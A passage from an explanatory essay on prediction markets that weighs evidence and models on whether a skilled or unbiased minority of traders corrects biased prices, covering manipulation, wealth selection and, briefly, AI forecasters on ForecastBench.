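They classed 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled. Another 29% had made money, but no more than luck could explain. The number of accounts classed as skilled is weak evidence of skill by itself, because about one in twenty guessers would pass such a test by chance after enough bets.

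In a second, more convincing test, the researchers classified accounts using some of the events and checked them on the rest, and 44% of the skilled accounts qualified again. About 5% would have if the label had reflected only luck. Nechepurenko puts the figure at roughly 10% in similar studies of mutual-fund managers. However, the researchers split the events at random, not by date, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have identified the skilled traders in advance.

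The skilled accounts' orders predicted both the next change in price and the final outcome. The method selects accounts whose bets paid off, so the result for outcomes is partly built in. Predicting the next price change is closer to what the marginal-trader hypothesis requires. Gómez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, adds that these accounts react to news as soon as it arrives and make prices more accurate throughout a market's life. Everyone else produces most of the trading volume but doesn't improve accuracy.

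This is stronger evidence than Kalshi's that a minority moves prices towards the truth. But the minority need not be unbiased in Forsythe and colleagues' sense. Nechepurenko points out that the skilled group may include sports bettors who react quickly to injury news, traders who exploit price differences between exchanges, and people with inside information. Sports and cryptocurrency markets accounted for 54% of Polymarket's volume. Traders in these markets can win by being faster or better informed, whereas the marginal traders in Iowa were supposed to win by judging much the same news without partisanship.

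Traders can predict an outcome without correcting the price. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts as suspected insiders: each opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. Their orders predicted the outcome, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected profitable accounts. But the amount they traded did not significantly reduce the error in the price.

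Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, found much less skill in Polymarket's contracts on wars and other geopolitical events. They also reversed the direction of trades at random, and they measured profits from predicting whether an event would happen separately from profits from predicting when. Among 71,133 accounts that had traded on at least five questions, 5.0% had significant profits from predicting whether events would happen, the share that luck would produce. Skill was somewhat more common among the most experienced accounts and in predicting dates, but still rare. The test could have missed some skilled traders because accounts needed only five questions to be included.

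Fan and colleagues also found that no group's recent purchases improved a forecast that already used current prices. Skilled traders could still be setting those prices. If their purchases move the price immediately, the price already reflects what they know, so tracking the purchases adds no further information.

### Profit is not the same as good forecasting

Gómez-Cram and colleagues use profit to identify skill, but Joshua Della Vedova argues that traders can profit without forecasting well. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises Della Vedova's study and quotes it at length. Across 222 million trades, ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

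Automated traders did better than casual traders because they paid lower prices. A winning contract bought at 50 cents earns 50 cents, but one bought at 85 cents earns only 15. On average, automated traders bought more than eight days before the outcome, while casual traders bought about three days before it, when the price had often already moved. According to Quantpedia, this timing explains about 70% of the automated traders' advantage. Much of the rest came from using limit orders.

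Della Vedova concludes that execution, or getting a good price, determines who profits. But the share of winning picks is a poor measure of forecasting skill. Anyone can be right about 85% of the time by buying fairly priced contracts at 85 cents. A trader who keeps paying 40 cents for contracts that win half the time is right less often, but estimates the probability better than the market does. Buying early at a good price can therefore be a forecasting skill, which Della Vedova's measure would count as execution.

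Evidence on market makers also makes this distinction less clear. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) found that regular market makers on Polymarket earned 91.4% of their profit when contracts paid out and less than 9% from buying and selling beforehand. Most of their profit therefore came from holding contracts that turned out to be worth more than they had paid, rather than from the spread.

They could do this without knowing much about any particular event. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. Market makers profit by taking the other side. Their trades correct this shared bias only partly, because if prices had reached the right level, betting against Yes would no longer have earned them anything extra.

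A scheme that gives AI forecasters more influence as they win more stakes could have the same problem. It might reward members who act first or exploit a common habit, even if their forecasts aren't the best calibrated.

### How small is the minority?

The 3 per cent amounts to 54,477 accounts, more than 280 times the number of traders in the whole Iowa market of 1988. A group that large could be accurate partly through the wisdom of crowds, with its members' errors cancelling out. In a group of twenty AI forecasters, 3 per cent is less than one member.

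The number of people who influence prices may be much smaller. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), written by three of the researchers behind Akey and colleagues' separate Polymarket study, reports that about 40% of users made a profit, but the top 0.1% of traders took roughly half of all the gains. On an exchange with 1.72 million accounts, the top 0.1% would be about 1,700 accounts, and some people have more than one. Large gains don't prove influence or skill, though. In the study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, the accounts they classed as lucky took about 69% of the gains.

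Kalshi's election markets were even more concentrated, with a few hundred people making 79% of the volume. Those traders had a lot of money and a neutral position. On Polymarket, the skilled minority seems to have moved prices while others did most of the trading.

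## How much money does an unbiased minority need?

The most active traders on Kalshi had a lot of money, and the marginal traders in Iowa had invested more than everyone else. How much money a minority needs to correct a price depends on how traders turn their beliefs into bets. Economists have worked out the price for two simple cases, one in which traders stake everything on whichever side looks cheap and one in which they bet more cautiously to protect their wealth.

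To see the difference, suppose the twenty forecasters from the earlier example each have $100 and trade a contract that pays $1 if an event with a true probability of 0.5 happens. The four calibrated traders believe the probability is 0.5. In the one-sided case the other sixteen all believe it is 0.8, and in the two-sided case nine believe it is 0.8 and seven believe it is 0.2.

### Traders who stake everything

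Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, derived the price for risk-neutral traders, who care about expected profit and not about risk. Each has a fixed budget and spends all of it on Yes if the price is below their belief, or on No if it is above. One Yes and one No together cost $1, and the Yes buyer's part of that dollar is the price. The price must therefore equal Yes buyers' share of all the money:

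price = share of the money held by traders whose belief is higher than the price.

In the one-sided case, at any price between 0.5 and 0.8, the sixteen biased traders put $1,600 on Yes and the four calibrated traders put $400 on No. Yes buyers have 80% of the money, so the price rises to 0.80. The price would be the same without the calibrated traders, so their $400 has no effect.

With more money, the calibrated traders could correct the price further. It would be 0.70 if they had 30% of the money and 0.60 if they had 40%. It would reach 0.50 only if they had half, because Yes and No cost the same at that price, so each dollar spent on one side must be matched by a dollar on the other.

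In the two-sided case, the calibrated traders' 20% of the money is enough. At a price of 0.50, nine traders put $900 on Yes and seven put $700 on No. The four calibrated traders expect no profit from either side at that price, so they are willing to balance the market by putting $100 on Yes and $300 on No. They would all switch to No if the price rose and to Yes if it fell. They could hold the price at 0.50 with only a ninth of the money, whereas without them it would be 0.56.

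Manski mainly argued that a price need not equal the traders' average belief. In his model, a price of π is compatible with any average between π² and 2π − π². The first version of *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) applied this to a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by June 2003. The contract cost 75 cents in October 2002, so the traders' average belief could have been anything from about 0.56 to 0.94.

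Manski also showed that the price stays the same if traders move their beliefs partway towards it. This is because they remain on the same side of the price, and risk-neutral traders stake their whole budget however small the expected profit. In this kind of market, a calibrated minority could become less confident in its own forecast and still have the same influence.

### Traders who protect their wealth

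Few people would stake everything they own on a small advantage. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) reply to Manski with models of traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. For these traders, losing half their money is as bad as doubling it is good, so they never risk all of it unless they are certain. Gamblers call this way of betting the Kelly rule, and it makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the gambler's probabilities are right.

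A trader with wealth w and belief p who follows this rule at a price of π buys

w(p − π) / (π(1 − π))

Each trader buys some number of Yes contracts, or No contracts if the number is negative. Purchases of Yes and No must match, so these numbers must add up to zero across all traders. That happens when the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth.

In the one-sided case this price is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, and in the two-sided case it is 0.53. These equal the simple means in the earlier table because everyone has the same amount of money. On a single question, the price in such a market is a weighted average, so someone running a group of forecasters could get the same result by fitting the weights directly.

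Calibrated traders remove a fraction of the shared bias equal to their fraction of the total money. The price reaches 0.50 only if the biased traders have no money.

It isn't clear which formula is closer to real markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices stay near the average belief for most ordinary levels of risk aversion. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls showed that about 62% of people thought Bush more likely to win. Assuming traders shared the public's beliefs, they estimated an average belief close to 55% under every set of assumptions they tried. But they warned that the match may be worse when beliefs split into two camps, as they might in a partisan market. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) notes that most studies of betting data find that bettors like risk, which would make the risk-neutral formula a better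 guide.

### Deep pockets and little fear of risk

The strong form of the marginal-trader hypothesis holds that a few unbiased traders can keep the price at their own belief whatever everyone else thinks. In the one-sided case, they must sell Yes contracts until the price falls to 50 cents.

Suppose the sixteen biased traders follow the Kelly rule. At a price of 50 cents, each wants 120 Yes contracts, or 1,920 in total, and someone has to put up $960 to take the other side. The four calibrated traders have only $400. Even with enough money, they would expect no profit from the bet at exactly 50 cents, so they would not take any of it if they were risk-averse. A risk-averse minority therefore always leaves some of the bias in the price, however much money it has.

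The table shows how the result depends on both groups' attitudes to risk. "Bold" traders are risk-neutral and "cautious" traders follow the Kelly rule.

| Calibrated traders | Biased traders | Price if the calibrated have 20% of the money | Share they need for a price of 0.55 | Share they need for 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | Bold | 0.80 | 45% | 50% |
| Cautious | Cautious | 0.74 | 83% | 100% |
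| Bold | Cautious | 0.64 | 31% | 37.5% |
| Cautious | Bold | 0.80 | 90% | 100% |

Boldness helps the calibrated traders most when the others are less bold. But even in their best case, they need more than a third of the money to remove the bias completely. Siemroth objects to the marginal-trader hypothesis because, if wealth is limited, a few informed traders can't always outbid many biased ones, who may be just as sure that they are right.

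The marginal traders in Iowa put in about a quarter of the money. If everyone else had shared the same bias and all had bet cautiously, the marginal traders would have removed roughly a quarter of the error. On Kalshi, people with more than 100 trades accounted for 55% of the money spent on the two presidential contracts. That share would be enough to correct a shared bias among bold traders, but would remove only a little over half of it among cautious ones. These comparisons are rough because spending is not the same as wealth and the Iowa contracts paid out according to vote share.

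Many gamblers who use the Kelly rule stake a fixed fraction of the amount it recommends. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) showed that this is equivalent to moving one's belief part of the way towards the price and then following the full rule. A trader's weight in the price becomes their wealth multiplied by the fraction staked. If the calibrated four in the one-sided case lose confidence and stake half as much, the price rises from 0.74 to 0.77. If they bet in full and the sixteen stake a tenth of the recommended amount, it falls to 0.59. A cautious trader who partly defers to the majority therefore loses influence, unlike in Manski's market.

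### Do richer traders know more?

In the cases so far, the calibrated traders have been no richer than anyone else. Siemroth argues that traders with more money have more reason to become well informed. Research takes the same effort whether a trader has $10 or $10,000 at stake, but the profit from choosing the right side grows with the stake. If so, a few rich traders could make a price more accurate both because they know more and because they can bet more.

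In Siemroth's model, risk-neutral traders start with an opinion and can then work to obtain a signal about the outcome. More effort makes the signal more reliable, but each improvement costs more than the one before. At a price of 0.5, a trader with 0.4 units of money who decides to investigate chooses a signal that is right 60% of the time. A trader with one unit chooses one that is right 75% of the time. (Siemroth measures money and effort in the same units, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

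One of the numerical examples resembles the one-sided case. Most traders start out believing the event has a probability near 0.7, but it will not happen. Without research, the price is 0.66. With research, the price falls to 0.60 if each trader has one unit of money and to 0.28 if each has five. The biased traders do much of the correcting, because traders whose opinion is close to the price have the most reason to investigate. They expect little profit from their opinion alone and could easily change their minds. Traders who strongly disagree with the price already expect a large profit, so they see less need for research.

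This could make the price accurate even if no traders start out unbiased. But everyone in the numerical example has the same budget, so it shows the effect of giving all traders more money rather than the effect of a rich minority. It also assumes that useful information is available and that the errors in traders' signals are independent. If everyone consulted the same mistaken source, more research would not correct the price.

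The Iowa data fit the theory, since the marginal traders had invested more than twice as much per person as the others. But people who already knew more may have chosen to invest more, which would also explain the data.

### How money moves to better forecasters

A minority that is too poor to correct the first price can become rich enough to correct later ones. Under the Kelly rule, a trader's wealth after each question is multiplied by

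- belief ÷ price, if the event happens
- (1 − belief) ÷ (1 − price), if it does not.

In the one-sided case the first price is 0.74. If the event happens, the calibrated traders' share of the money falls from 20% to 13.5%, and the next price is 0.76. If it doesn't happen, their share rises to 38.5% and the next price is 0.68. They lose money half the time, but their gains are larger than their losses.

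This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. If we treat each trader's share of the money as the probability that their forecasts are the correct ones, Bayes' rule raises or lowers that probability after each outcome by exactly the factors above. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* proves a similar equivalence for language models that reinvest their winnings as wagers.

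Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders whose beliefs about the probability of an event were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event happened, traders who believed the probability was about two thirds had the most money, and the distribution of wealth matched the one that Bayes' rule gives. The traders never changed their beliefs, so the price improved only because money moved between them.

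To see how long the correction takes, compare the calibrated traders' money with the biased traders' money. Each time the event happens, the ratio is multiplied by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each time it doesn't, by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows by

½ ln 0.625 + ½ ln 2.5 = 0.223

per question. This quantity is the relative entropy, a measure of how far a belief is from the true probability, and its unit is the nat. The calibrated traders start with a quarter as much money as the others, so they need ln 4 / 0.223, or about 6 questions, to draw level. To hold 95% of the money they need about 19.

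If the biased traders believe the probability is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the relative entropy is only 0.0204 nats and the correction takes about eleven times as long. The table also shows the effect of starting the calibrated traders with less money.

| Calibrated traders' initial share | Questions to draw level, others believe 0.8 | Questions to hold 95%, others believe 0.8 | Questions to draw level, others believe 0.6 | Questions to hold 95%, others believe 0.6 |
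| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6 | 19 | 68 | 212 |
| 5% | 13 | 26 | 144 | 289 |
| 1% | 21 | 34 | 225 | 369 |

The size of the bias matters more than how much money the unbiased minority starts with, because wealth compounds. For small errors around 0.5, relative entropy is about twice the square of the error, so halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to correct it. A small bias distorts the forecasts less, but it can last for hundreds of questions.

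These are typical times, and luck can change them a lot. After 19 questions in the original one-sided case, the biased traders still have an 18% chance of having more money than the calibrated ones. This happens if at least 12 of the 19 events occur.

The questions also have to be independent. Suppose seven questions always have the same outcome, as the battleground states did in 2024, but the traders bet on them one after another without noticing the connection. The calibrated traders' share falls from 20% to less than 1% if all seven events happen, and rises to more than 99% if none does. The two results are equally likely, and each comes from what is effectively a single piece of evidence.

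### The cost of waiting

Beygelzimer and colleagues also put a limit on how much accuracy the market loses while the money is moving. They measured accuracy by log loss, which is −ln of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, added up over all questions. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better. For every trader i with an initial share wᵢ of the money,

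market's total log loss ≤ trader i's total log loss + ln(1/wᵢ).

The difference between the market's loss and the best trader's is called regret. Multiplying the changes in a trader's wealth from each question shows that the trader's final share is their initial share, wᵢ, times e raised to the power of the market's loss minus the trader's loss. The bound follows because no share can be greater than 1.

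In the one-sided case, the four calibrated traders make identical forecasts, so they count as one trader with 20% of the money. The market's total loss therefore cannot exceed theirs by more than ln 5, or 1.61 nats, however many questions there are. A fixed average that stays at 0.74 has an expected loss 0.131 nats higher than theirs on each question, or about 13 nats over 100 questions. The market does much better than simple averaging here, but only because the same traders carry their winnings from one question to the next.

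The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent chooses to do the most damage, and it doesn't require anyone to be calibrated. But it only guarantees that the market will forecast almost as well as the best trader, so if that trader forecasts badly, the market may too.

A related guarantee holds for markets in which a formula sets the price after each trade. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, showed that any such market is equivalent to an algorithm for learning which experts to trust. If the organiser's possible losses are limited, the algorithm's regret (its shortfall against the best single expert) grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

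### When do accurate traders win in the long run?

The market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who make inaccurate predictions lose their influence in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a wider class of economies with complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome. They found that survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Their later survey adds that the result requires total wealth not to grow or shrink too quickly.

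Patience matters because traders who spend their winnings have less to bet next time. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2008), combines patience and accuracy into a score, which is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor (a measure of patience) minus the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs, measured relative to the true probabilities. Traders who score below the highest in the market eventually lose all their influence. In the survey's example with Kelly traders, the discount factor is the fraction of wealth that a trader reinvests each round. A trader who believes 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 can make up for this bias by reinvesting about 2% more than a calibrated rival. A professional who lives off trading profits could therefore lose out to a biased hobbyist who never withdraws money.

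Blume and Easley also give an example of how selection can fail when traders can't bet directly against each other. One trader knows that an asset will double their money, and another wrongly believes it will triple it. Both can only buy the asset, so the optimist's mistake just leads the optimist to save more. They start with equal wealth, but by the tenth period the trader with correct beliefs has only 2.5% of their combined wealth. A yes/no contract avoids this problem because the trader with correct beliefs could take the other side of the optimist's bets.

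The finding that attitudes to risk don't affect survival depends on traders planning their saving over the long term. It doesn't apply to the bold traders in the earlier table, who stake everything on each question. In the one-sided case, a calibrated trader who does this has an even chance of losing everything on the first question and a 1 in 32 chance of still having money after five. The traders who correct a single price most strongly are therefore the least likely to have money left to correct later ones.

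Selection also can't make the price more accurate in the long run than the best trader. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated a market with two traders who put the probability of an event at 0.3 and 0.8 when the true probability was 0.6. When both followed the full Kelly rule, the trader who believed 0.8 eventually took all the money, and the price settled at 0.8. When they staked only 1% of what the rule recommends, both survived and the price averaged 0.6, because their opposite errors still offset each other. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* likewise describes how a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the benefit of biases that cancel out.

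In the two-sided case, the calibrated minority steadies the price over time. Without them, the first price among Kelly traders is 0.54, which is nearly right. But the two camps are equally far from the truth, so neither gains on the other on average, and which one is richer depends on luck. Each time the event happens, the camp that believes 0.8 becomes four times richer relative to the other. The price reaches 0.77 once the event has happened two more times than it has failed to happen, and 0.24 if there are two more failures instead. Over a long series of questions, the price keeps swinging between values close to 0.2 and 0.8. If the four calibrated traders are present, they tend to gain on both camps, and the price settles at 0.5.

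## When do unbiased traders fail to correct a price?

In the formulas above, calibrated traders bet whenever they disagree with the price and always have money available. Real traders may not notice an error, may consider it too small to trade on, or may have no money on the exchange at the time.

### A shared bias that few traders opposed

Anyone can open a market on Manifold, and some users open markets about their own lives, such as whether they will go to the gym three times this week. Other users then bet on the answer with mana, the site's play money. *Crowds Believe in You* used records downloaded in October 2026 to compare 6,150 of these personal markets, opened by 1,660 users, with 6,272 markets on outside events, opened by users who had never opened a personal market.

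The final price of the personal markets averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of them resolved Yes, so traders overestimated people's success by 4.4 percentage points. The error for outside events was 0.9 points. Among markets still in doubt, with a final price between 20% and 80%, the error was 9.4 points for personal markets and 1.2 points for outside events.

Judging by the averages, personal markets seem to have been overpriced from the start, and traders failed to correct them. Nearly all markets opened at the default price of 50%, which was about 5 points too high for personal markets and 8 points too high for outside events. By the close, trading had removed most of the error for outside events but almost none for personal markets. The researchers say instead that the overpricing arose through trading, because personal markets were not overpriced at the start compared with other markets at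 the same price.

Personal markets did have fewer traders. The median personal market attracted nine traders besides its creator and 383 mana in bets from them, compared with 12 traders and 1,542 mana for markets on outside events. But this explains only part of why personal markets were more overpriced. The gap was 3.5 points across all markets and still 2.3 points among those with at least 15 traders besides the creator. Experienced traders picked the winning side more often than other traders in markets on outside events, but had no clear advantage in personal ones.

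Orders from the people whose goals were at stake supplied 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. Nearly half of that 38% came on the last day. The people whose goals were at stake are a poor model for an unbiased minority, because they could influence the outcome and usually decided how the market resolved.

It isn't clear why the other traders were too optimistic. They may have shared the person's hopes, or they may have taken a stated goal as evidence that the person would achieve it. Markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as an illness or a relapse, were not noticeably overpriced, which fits both explanations.

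Removing the bias would not have helped much. The researchers fitted a correction on markets from before 2025 and applied it to later ones, where it lowered the Brier score by only 1.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. The prices' main weakness was that they did not separate successes from failures well enough. Unbiased traders who knew nothing about the person could have lowered the average price, but they could not have supplied the information needed to separate the two better.

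### Random bets with lasting effects

Outside an experiment, researchers rarely know what the price would have been without the bias. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem by creating the errors themselves. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to have their price raised by 5 points, lowered by 5 points or left alone. Their bets carried no information, so an efficient market should have reversed the price changes.

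The pushes created a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the two groups. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had therefore undone 25% of the effect after a week but only 44% after 60 days, or 41% in the markets that were still open. The gap at 60 days could plausibly have been from about 3 to 8 points.

The table shows how much traders reversed the push within a week in different kinds of market. Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, gave traders another estimate to compare with the price.

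| Characteristic of the market | Undone in markets with it | Undone in other markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the researchers did not assign these characteristics at random. But the correction was partial in every group. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, they undid only 37% of the push in a week.

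One likely reason is that correcting the price paid little. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 mana (then $2) to move. If the true chance is 50% and a push has raised the price to 55%, a trader who spends about $2 moving it back can expect to gain roughly 10 cents.

Traders also can't tell a random bet from an informed one, so it may be reasonable for them to move their forecasts towards the new price. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated this with 11 traders who followed the Kelly rule and whose beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the traders ignored the price in forming their beliefs, they undid about 40% of a 5-point push, then stopped because betting more would have been riskier than they wanted. When they adopted the market price as their belief, they undid none of the push.

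Real money did not clearly change the result. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. A gap remained on each of the six days for which they had full data. Among markets with recent trading, people undid 43% of the push, compared with 51% in the play-money experiment.

Other markets can correct much faster. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast their results with a 1998 experiment by Colin Camerer, who placed large bets on random racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Races are frequent and similar, so bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be and more easily recognise unusual ones.

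### One rich trader in a simulated market

A biased trader with enough money can keep pushing a price in the wrong direction. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than anyone else. The ordinary traders received noisy but unbiased signals about the state of the race, while the whale always valued the contract at 0.1 above its expected value.

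For a market that has settled down, Smart and colleagues derived the formula

error in the price = whale's share of the money × whale's error.

This is the wealth-weighted average from the Kelly market again. A whale with 40% of the money moves the price by 0.04, and a whale with 10% moves it by 0.01. Smart and colleagues report that, in their main set-up, the whale needed about 40% of the money to cause meaningful error. The formula has no threshold, so about 40% is probably where the whale's effect became visible above the ordinary noise in the price.

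The whale gains influence when other traders move their beliefs towards the price. Under the rule for traders who stake a fraction of the Kelly amount, a whale with 30% of the money has 46% of the weight in the price if everyone else moves halfway towards it. If they all adopt the price fully, the whale has all the weight. In the simulations, weak or moderate copying had little effect on how fast the price recovered, but very strong copying slowed the recovery and made the price swing. The error also lasted longer when traders were slow to update their beliefs.

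Few traders on a large exchange will own 40% of the money, but under this formula a group with the same total wealth and bias as a whale has the same effect. Smart and colleagues also simulated markets without a whale and gave every trader the same bias. The price became less accurate as this bias grew, but changing the traders' budgets or attitudes to risk made almost no difference.

### The Romney bettor on Intrade

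A real example is the 2012 US presidential election market on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) analysed every trade in this market, which had 6,300 accounts. One trader bet almost $7 million on Mitt Romney to beat Barack Obama and lost all of it. In the last two weeks, this trader supplied a third of all the money bet on Romney.

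For months, Obama's price was 5 to 10 percentage points lower on Intrade than on Betfair, although the contracts were nearly identical. Traders could in principle buy Obama contracts on Intrade, bet against him on Betfair and profit whoever won. But they had to put up the full stake on both exchanges, convert dollars to pounds and pay Betfair a fee on any winnings there.

On election day, the large trader posted orders to buy tens of thousands of Romney contracts at about 30% of their maximum payout and to sell Obama contracts at about 70%. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above 70% first had to buy everything on offer at that price. At 7:30 p.m. this would have cost more than $100,000, and traders could not transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. Obama's price rose on Betfair as results came in but stayed near 70% on Intrade. When the trader withdrew at about 9 p.m., the Intrade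 price jumped to the Betfair level. The trader returned about an hour later, and a gap opened again.

This comes close to the direct test that the Iowa studies lacked, because a trader who was setting the price left and the price changed. But here the price became more accurate. About 73% of this trader's volume came from limit orders that other people accepted, the behaviour Forsythe and colleagues used to identify marginal traders.

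Rothschild and Sethi can't tell whether the trader was trying to help Romney's campaign by making him look competitive or sincerely thought the price was too low. A sincere bettor could have bet on Romney more cheaply on Betfair, although Betfair was harder for Americans to use.

Rothschild and Sethi also raise a broader objection to the marginal-trader hypothesis. Leaving aside people who exploited brief inconsistencies between prices, only 6% of traders, with 15% of the volume, were reasonably willing to bet on either candidate. They conclude that most information must have reached the price through traders who favoured one side. But always betting the same way doesn't prove bias, because if Obama's price was too low for months, a calibrated trader should have kept buying Obama.

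### Can manipulators make prices more accurate?

Hanson and Oprea (2009) reached the opposite conclusion about manipulators in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. In their model, a manipulator is willing to lose money to move the price toward a target. The other traders know that a manipulator may be present but don't know the target, and they can put effort into learning about the event.

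Suppose the other traders expect the manipulator to push the price up by 10 points on average. They sell enough to offset this, so the expected part of the push has no effect. The unexpected part works like random betting, which informed traders profit from. The larger these potential profits, the more research traders do, which makes the price more accurate on average.

Hanson's *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that prices are better on average when traders know that manipulators might be present, because the traders then research and trade more. This can be true even though a manipulator who buys more does raise the price once everyone else has decided what to do.

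The Manifold experiment doesn't test that claim, because Rasooly and Rozzi measured what happened after unexpected pushes and did not compare markets where people feared manipulation with markets where they did not. Smart and colleagues' simulation includes half of the mechanism, in that well-informed traders earned more when a whale was present. Those traders could not respond by doing more research, because the simulation fixed how well informed each trader was.

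Hanson and Oprea's result is therefore most relevant when traders suspect manipulation, can find out more about the event and have the money to act on what they learn. An earlier version of their paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes risk-neutral traders, who don't hold back to protect their wealth. On Intrade, people had noticed the strange orders by the afternoon of election day, but they could not bring in money fast enough. In Manifold's personal markets, the problem was an error that most traders seem to have shared, and people don't offset a bias they don't know they have.

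Laboratory evidence is mixed. Hanson has cited his 2006 experiment with Oprea and Porter as support for the theory. But *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), which Porter also co-wrote, presents laboratory evidence against the view that prediction markets resist manipulation.

### When the correctors run out of money

Traders can spot an error, bet against it and still fail to correct it if they run out of money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies this problem in financial markets. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. Shleifer and Vishny argue that it nearly always needs money and is usually risky, although textbooks describe it as needing no money and involving no risk.

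"The Limits of Arbitrage" gives the example of a contract on German government bonds that costs 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down deposits of 6,500 marks. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the trader must immediately pay another 5,000 marks. A trader who can't pay has to close the position at a loss, even though the two prices may eventually meet.

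Unbiased traders are more likely to fail to correct a price when they manage other people's money. Their investors see the losses but can't easily tell whether the traders were wrong or the price has moved further from its true value, so they may withdraw their money when the expected profit is highest. In one version of Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that loses 10% on its trades loses another 10% to withdrawals, so it has only 80% of its money left to bet against a larger error. Traders bet less from the start if they expect such withdrawals.

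The prediction market Intrade made traders deposit their maximum possible loss in advance, so it never had to demand more money when a price moved against them. But the deposit ties up their money until the event is decided. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, has a 65% chance of paying $1 and will resolve in two years. The expected return is about 8%, or 4% a year, and the buyer loses everything 35% of the time. A trader who could earn 4% a year from a savings account has little reason to correct the price.

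### Liquidity, position limits and attention

A liquid market, in which people can trade large amounts without moving the price much, gives informed traders a reason to take part. The lack of money in Kalshi's House contracts may have contributed to their poor forecasts. But liquidity also makes an existing error more expensive to remove. For this reason, Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a price push of the same size would last longer in a very large market. Liquidity therefore helps only if well-funded traders are looking for mistakes, which may be why recent trading was the best predictor of correction on Manifold.

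Informed traders also need to be free to take large positions. Crane and Strumpf blamed PredictIt's cap on positions for keeping informed traders from outweighing partisans, whereas Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on large trades to keep very rich traders from distorting prices. A cap helps when one rich trader is wrong and most others are roughly right, but if most traders share a bias, it prevents the few who don't from betting enough to correct the price.

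Finally, somebody has to notice the error. A second estimate makes this easier. Betfair's prices did this for Intrade, and Metaculus forecasts may have done it for some Manifold questions. Traders in the personal markets could have learned from Manifold's public records that fewer than half of such markets resolve Yes, but apparently too few of them checked or were willing to bet on it.

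## Do AI forecasters share the same errors?

AI models that tend to err in the same direction would resemble the over-optimistic traders in Manifold's personal markets. If the models err in opposite directions, their biases could cancel out, as may have happened with partisan traders in the Iowa market.

### How accurate are AI forecasters now?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

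Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems receive the market price with each of these questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August 2026 had clearly beaten that price, and that 442 had done worse. Systems that start from the same price will share any error in it.

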